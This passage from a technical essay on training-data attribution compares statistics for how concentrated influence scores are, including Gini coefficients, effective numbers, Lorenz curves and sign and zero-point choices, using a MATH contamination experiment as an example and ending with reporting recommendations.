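A contamination test by Dagli and colleagues gives a practical reason to keep negative scores. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on ordinary web text mixed with problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and included 100 copies of each leaked problem. At the middle of three contamination levels, the models solved about 86 per cent of the leaked problems and 11.5 per cent of the others, so the copies had clearly influenced the models. An attribution method should therefore connect each leaked problem with its copies in the training data.

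Dagli and colleagues looked closely at the scores from LoGRA, an influence-function method that compresses gradients to save memory. One model had 45 leaked problems, and their training copies fell into three groups:

| Position of the training copy among all scores | Leaked problems |
|---|---|
| Top 0.20% | 15 |
| Bottom 0.18%, with large negative scores | 12 |
| Around the top 2%, with scores near zero | 18 |

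An analyst who searched both ends of the ranking would find 27 of the 45 copies, but only 15 after discarding the negative scores. If the positions were random, the bottom 0.18 per cent would contain fewer than one of the 45 copies on average, so chance cannot explain the 12 found there. Across nine contaminated models, 62.1 per cent of the copies had scores among the 100 highest or 100 lowest, compared with about 1.1 per cent expected by chance.

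The negative scores are hard to take literally. If the query and its training copy have the same loss gradient g, and the output is the log-probability, the influence formula reduces to

$$I_f(z)=g^\top H^{-1}g,$$

which is positive for any positive definite H. A copy of the exact text should therefore support the answer. The large negative scores more likely come from errors in the approximation, or from differences between the two gradients, than from copies that taught the model to avoid the right solution.

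The result therefore also counts against reporting the two tails separately, because 12 of the training copies would appear among the documents opposing the answer. Absolute values work best in this case, but they would be misleading for the image classifier, where the negative examples seem to oppose the right class for understandable reasons. Before choosing a total, researchers can check how often an attribution method gets the sign right on planted documents whose effect they know.

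Averaging can make documents with large scores look unimportant when their positive and negative values cancel. Dagli and colleagues list a score of 4,624 for the training copies in this model, presumably an average over the 45 problems, while the highest score in the pool averaged 391,870 per problem. Large positive and negative scores for the copies probably cancelled to give the lower figure.

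The paper's own method never gives negative scores in this test, so it could not have produced a second group like LoGRA's. Its lowest hundred scores were all exactly zero.

### Moving the zero point

An influence score of zero means that one more copy of the document would not change the output. Some common analysis steps shift this zero point. The simplest is centring, which subtracts the average score from each document's score. The ranking stays the same, but the shares change because the total does. For the original ten documents, whose average is 10, centring gives scores of 30, 10, 0, −2, −4, −5, −6, −7, −8 and −8.

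| Change to every score | Positive total | Top document | Gini, with negatives as zeros | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 10 | 40 | 75% | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| None | 100 | 40% | 0.516 | 4.43 |
| Add 10 | 200 | 25% | 0.258 | 7.6 |

The fitted exponent also changes, because it depends on the ratios between scores. With a cutoff of 5, the six highest scores gave a tail exponent of 1.25. Adding 10 to every score and to the cutoff raises the exponent for the same six documents to 2.47. The effect is small only when the shift is much smaller than the cutoff.

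Contrasting two outputs can have the same effect as centring. To find out why a model gave one answer rather than another, an analyst can use the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities as the query. Influence is linear in the output, so a document's score for the contrast is its score for the first answer minus its score for the second. If each of the ten documents scores 10 for the second answer, the contrast scores equal the centred scores above. General text that makes both answers more probable cancels out, often leaving a smaller group of documents that favour one answer. The top share of 75 per cent is correct for the contrast, but it does not measure how widely the model's ability to produce the first answer is spread over the corpus.

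Centring also makes sense when the length of a training run is fixed, because adding one document then means leaving out another. A document's centred score, its raw score minus the average, estimates the effect of putting it in place of a typical document. The raw score estimates the effect of adding it without leaving anything out. For a fully converged model, the two scores are equal when the average is taken over the complete training set, because that average is zero.

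Some attribution methods produce scores with no meaningful zero. Several of the methods that Dagli and colleagues compare with their own rank documents by the similarity of text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If those similarities ran from 0.7 to 0.9, no document's share of the total could be more than 1.29 times any other's, and influence would seem almost perfectly equal across the corpus. Subtracting 0.7 from every similarity would leave the ranking unchanged but make influence look far more concentrated.

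## The same scores under different statistics

Two analysts can agree on every score and on the total but still disagree about which of two behaviours has more concentrated sources. Suppose an attribution method scores the same 1,000 documents for two behaviours, P and Q. For P, one document has 30 per cent of the influence and the other 999 share the rest equally. For Q, 100 documents share 90 per cent equally and the other 900 share the rest equally.

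| Statistic | P | Q | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top document | 30% | 0.9% | P |
| Share of the top 100 | 37% | 90% | Q |
| Gini coefficient | 0.30 | 0.80 | Q |
| Effective number of order 1 | 232 | 172 | Q |
| Effective number of order 2 | 11 | 123 | P |
| Effective number of order infinity | 3.3 | 111 | P |

Even effective numbers can rank the two lists differently, depending on their order, and the ranking reverses at an order of about 1.09. A fitted power-law exponent would not show which list is more concentrated, because neither list resembles a power law.

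All of these figures are correct, and which ones matter depends on what the auditor wants to do. If the effects of removing documents add up, the auditor would have to remove the following numbers of documents:

| Influence to remove | Documents for P | Documents for Q |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 28 |
| 50% | 287 | 56 |
| 90% | 858 | 100 |

P is easier to weaken and Q is easier to eliminate.

### Crossing Lorenz curves

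The rankings conflict because the two Lorenz curves cross. With documents ordered from lowest score to highest, P's curve rises in a straight line to 70 per cent at the 999th document, then jumps to 100 per cent. Q's curve reaches 10 per cent at the 900th document and climbs steeply from there. The curves cross at about the 964th document, so P has the larger top-k share for k up to 36, and Q has the larger share from 37 onwards.

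P has the lower Gini coefficient because its curve is higher over most of the range. It also has the lower effective number of order 2, because its top document alone accounts for more than 99 per cent of the sum of squared shares.

If the Lorenz curves do not cross, the choice of statistic hardly matters. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, showed that economists can rank two income distributions with the same mean without choosing a particular utility function if and only if their Lorenz curves do not cross. Jacquemain (2017), in *Lorenz curves interpretations of the Bruss-Duerinckx theorem for resource dependent branching processes*, explains that all sensible inequality indices agree on which distribution is more equal if one curve lies above the other, but at least two sensible indices disagree if the curves cross.

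If two influence lists have the same length, the one with the higher Lorenz curve has a lower Gini coefficient and a larger effective number at every finite order above 0. Its top-k share is never larger, though the two lists may tie for some k. A fitted exponent may rank the lists differently because it depends only on the scores above the cutoff.

For lists of different lengths, the curve to compare plots the top-k share against k. Economists who study markets call it a concentration curve. *Concentration measures as an element in testing the structure-conduct-performance paradigm* (du Pisanie, 2013) used hypothetical markets to test whether common measures rank two markets correctly when their concentration curves do not cross. The sum of squared shares, the entropy and a family of "numbers equivalents" (another name for Hill numbers) always ranked them correctly. The Gini coefficient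 and top shares sometimes failed, and du Pisanie recommends disregarding or reworking studies that used them.

The Gini coefficient can fail to identify the more concentrated of two lists. A list of two documents that hold 50 per cent each has a higher cumulative share than the ten-document example at every rank until both reach 100 per cent. However, its Gini coefficient is 0, because its two scores are equal, while the ten-document example has a coefficient of 0.516.

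Weaker criteria also exist for curves that cross. *Almost Dominance* (2023) describes Zheng's criterion, which accepts a ranking if one Lorenz curve lies above the other almost everywhere, and uses a coefficient to measure how nearly this holds. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) develops a weaker ordering for predictors whose curves cross once, as those of P and Q do. Such criteria need to be applied carefully to influence scores. About 98 per cent of the area between the curves of P and Q lies where P's curve is higher, so P looks almost uniformly less concentrated than Q. The other 2 per cent reflects the document that holds 30 per cent of the influence, which an auditor would want to read first.

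### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

Another way to choose a statistic is to decide in advance how it should behave. Hurley and Rickard set out six criteria for a measure of sparsity, four of them from work on the distribution of wealth. The table applies the criteria to the Gini coefficient and to the sum of squared shares, which is the reciprocal of the effective number of order 2.

| Criterion | Change to the list | Required effect | Gini coefficient | Sum of squared shares |
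|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Part of a high score moves to a lower one, without reversing their order | Falls | Meets it | Meets it |
| Scaling | Every score is multiplied by the same number | None | Meets it | Meets it |
| Rising Tide | Every score rises by the same amount | Falls | Meets it | Meets it |
| Cloning | Every document is listed twice | None | Meets it | Halves |
| Bill Gates | One score, already large enough, keeps growing | Rises | Meets it | Meets it |
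| Babies | Documents with a score of zero join the list | Rises | Meets it | Stays the same |

Only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria, but the fifteen measures compared did not include top shares or fitted exponents. They did include the square root of the sum of squared shares, as the ratio of the L2 norm to the L1 norm. Hurley and Rickard's table marks this ratio as failing Rising Tide, but this appears to be a mistake. Their test for that criterion raises the scores 1, 3 and 5 to 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, which lowers the ratio from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires.

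Some of the six criteria follow from others. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that meets Robin Hood and Scaling also meets Bill Gates. Rising Tide follows from the same two, because adding a constant to every score brings all the shares closer to the average. Hurley and Rickard also prove that Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together imply Babies.

A list with scores of 3 and 1 shows how the proof for Babies works:

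1. List the two documents three times: 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1. By Cloning, the measure stays the same.
2. Give the last pair's scores to the first two pairs: 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 0, 0. This is Robin Hood in reverse, so the measure rises.
3. Multiply every score by two thirds: 3, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0. By Scaling, the measure stays the same.
4. This is the list 3, 1, 0 written twice. By Cloning, that list has the same value, so adding a zero to 3 and 1 raised the measure.

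The criteria therefore reduce to Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning. The Gini coefficient meets all three and the sum of squared shares meets only the first two, so the choice between them depends only on Cloning. Hurley and Rickard call Cloning arguable for some applications.

The criteria also do not settle whether P or Q is more concentrated, because two measures that meet all six rank them in opposite orders. One is the sum of squared shares multiplied by the number of documents. It meets the criteria because the multiplication cancels the halving under Cloning and makes the measure rise when zeros are added to the list. This measure is 90 for P and 8 for Q, so it ranks P as more concentrated. The other is the Gini coefficient, which ranks Q as more concentrated.

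### Irrelevant text and copied documents

Most of a pretraining corpus has nothing to do with any particular query. Adding more irrelevant text raises the Gini coefficient but leaves the effective number unchanged, while copying every document raises the effective number but leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged. By the proof above, no statistic that meets Robin Hood and Scaling can stay the same under both changes, so an analyst has to choose which change the statistic should ignore.

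The argument for the effective number is that irrelevant text does not change the list of documents an auditor has to read. If fifty documents taught a model to recommend a dangerous dose, there are still fifty after someone adds a million pages of cookery to the scan. *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity* (Kvålseth, 2022) requires that a measure of market concentration stay the same when irrelevant items are added, a property it calls zero-indifference. Zero-indifference directly contradicts the Babies criterion. A measure with this property also avoids the saturation that makes Gini coefficients from large corpora hard to tell apart.

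The case for the Gini coefficient is that sources are harder to find among more irrelevant text. Suppose a filter catches all fifty influential documents but also flags 1 per cent of the irrelevant ones. It would produce four or five false alarms in a set of 500 documents and about 50,000 in a corpus of 5 million. An analyst who wants to know how rare the influential documents are needs a statistic that reflects this difference.

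If developers listed every training document twice, the average loss would be the same function of the parameters, so minimizing it would give the same model. It therefore seems odd to call that model's sources less concentrated. But anyone who wanted to remove the sources would have to find and delete twice as many files, which is a reason to count them as less concentrated.

Hall and Tideman proposed that splitting every share into k equal parts should divide a concentration index by k. The reciprocal of the effective number has this property. Kvålseth rejected the requirement, partly because such splits don't happen in real markets. This objection is weaker for training data, where cutting text into sequences of 512 tokens instead of 1,024 splits nearly every sequence in two.

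The disagreement about zeros and copies largely disappears if the analyst reports the number of documents, n. Dividing the effective number by n gives a fraction that stays the same under copying and falls when irrelevant documents join the list. The Gini coefficient can be converted in the other direction, into a count:

$$n(1-G).$$

For m equal contributors and any number of zeros, this count is m. Its reciprocal is the Rosenbluth index, one of the measures that passed du Pisanie's test. The count is 701 for P and 200 for Q, so Q is still more concentrated by this measure. The conflict over P and Q therefore comes from how much weight each statistic gives the largest scores, and no adjustment for corpus size will remove it.

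A closer look at the low scores might remove the conflict. The 999 equal scores for P could be noise that an attribution method gives to every document. If the analyst subtracts this noise from both lists, P has one contributor and Q has 100 equal ones. P is then more concentrated by every statistic in the first table except the top-100 share, which is 100 per cent for both. If the low scores for P are real, 70 per cent of its influence is spread over almost the whole list and the statistics still conflict.

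For a pretraining scan, the effective number seems the better choice for the main figure, because the amount of irrelevant text is partly an accident of the scan. This is a judgement about purpose that no set of criteria can prove. *The Herfindahl Index in Theory and Practice* argues the same for markets, where a measure is justified if it captures the features of firm sizes that affect competition. The equivalent test for an influence statistic would be whether it predicts how much of a behaviour disappears when developers remove documents and retrain the model.

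### How each statistic responds to changes

The table covers the changes most likely to differ between two studies. It assumes that the other documents' scores stay the same and that a document's chunks add up to its original score. The last column uses the ten-document example, with its top score raised from 40 to 80.

| Statistic | Every document copied | Zeros added | Documents split into chunks | Larger random scan | Largest score doubled |
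|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top k documents | Falls | Unchanged | Falls or stays the same | Falls | 40% to 57% (k = 1) |
| Share of a fixed top percentage | Unchanged | Rises | Can rise or fall | Roughly stable, but rises with a very heavy tail | 40% to 57% (top 10%) |
| Gini coefficient | Unchanged | Rises | Can rise or fall | Roughly stable, but rises with a very heavy tail | 0.516 to 0.626 |
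| Effective number of order 2 | Doubles | Unchanged | Rises | Rises | 4.43 to 2.78 |
| Tail exponent ζ | Unchanged | Unchanged if the cutoff stays the same | Can rise or fall | Stable if the power law holds | 1.25 to 1.09 (cutoff of 5) |

Chunking can raise or lower the Gini coefficient, depending on which documents are long. Splitting the highest-scoring of the ten documents into four equal chunks lowers the coefficient from 0.516 to 0.32. Splitting each of the two lowest-scoring documents into four instead raises it to 0.68. If every document splits into the same number of equal chunks, the coefficient does not change.

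How much the statistics change when the largest score changes depends on how much influence that document already has. Doubling the top score for P lowers the effective number of order 2 from 11 to 4.7 and raises the Gini coefficient from 0.30 to 0.46. Doubling one of the hundred high scores for Q nearly doubles the top share, from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent, but lowers the effective number only from 123 to 122 and raises the Gini coefficient only from 0.800 to 0.802. An error in a single score therefore distorts the results most when one document dominates.

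Hurley and Rickard tested how sample size affects their fifteen measures by drawing more and more values from a Poisson distribution, which has a thin tail. Only the Gini coefficient and two others settled on a stable value.

### What a report has to state

Two concentration figures are comparable only if they rest on the same choices, the first of which is the total. Readers need to know whether the total is positive, gross or net, and which documents it covers. If an analyst filters a corpus down to 10,000 sequences that hold a tenth of all the influence, a document with 5 per cent of the filtered total has 0.5 per cent of the corpus total.

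*Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (Goswami, Murthy and Das, 2016) gives an extreme example of how the choice of total can change a result. In a ring of 1,000 people who each know two neighbours, everyone has the same number of connections, so the Gini coefficient is 0. Replacing the actual total in the formula with the number of connections that would exist if everyone knew everyone raises the index to 0.998.

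Reports also need to define the unit they count, which may be a document, a fixed-length sequence or a whole website, and say how they combine scores within it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) scores a data source by averaging the influence of its documents. A website with 1,000 pages scoring 0.01 each therefore scores 0.01, far below a website with a single page scoring 0.5. If the scores were summed instead, the first site would score 10 and the second 0.5. Market statistics have a similar problem. du Pisanie notes that South African figures often count each factory of a company separately, which understates concentration because one owner makes the decisions for all of them.

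Every figure should come with the number of units scored and how the researchers selected them, because a filter such as word overlap removes much of the irrelevant text.

A report should give the fraction of scores that are zero and say whether the statistic includes them. It should also explain where the zeros come from, since a zero can be a measured absence of influence, a negative score that the analyst replaced, or a product of the fitting method. For example, in their fine-tuning results, Dagli and colleagues fitted the scores of 100,000 FLAN examples to measurements from only 100 subsets. A least-squares fit with an l1 penalty always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero scores than measurements, which here means at most 100. The published median is 32,873 non-zero scores. If the solver reached the optimum, an equally good solution had a Gini coefficient of at least 0.999,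 compared with the published 0.80. If the solver stopped early, the number of zeros depends on when it stopped.

The sign convention and the number of training runs can also matter. In *Small edits, large models*, the most negative scores mark the most influential documents, so keeping only positive scores would discard them. The scores also depend on the order in which the model saw the documents during fine-tuning, and pilot work for the paper indicated that a single run can contain noise that the method's internal checks do not reveal.

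Finally, researchers have to report how they combined the queries. If each of fifty queries draws all its influence from a different document, the average top-1 share is 100 per cent, but pooling the queries with equal weights gives a top-1 share of 2 per cent. A complete statement for a typical query, with invented numbers, might be: "Among 5 million randomly sampled sequences of 512 tokens, the top 1 per cent held 30 per cent of the positive total, with negative scores set to zero (median of 40 queries, range 15 to 45 per cent)."
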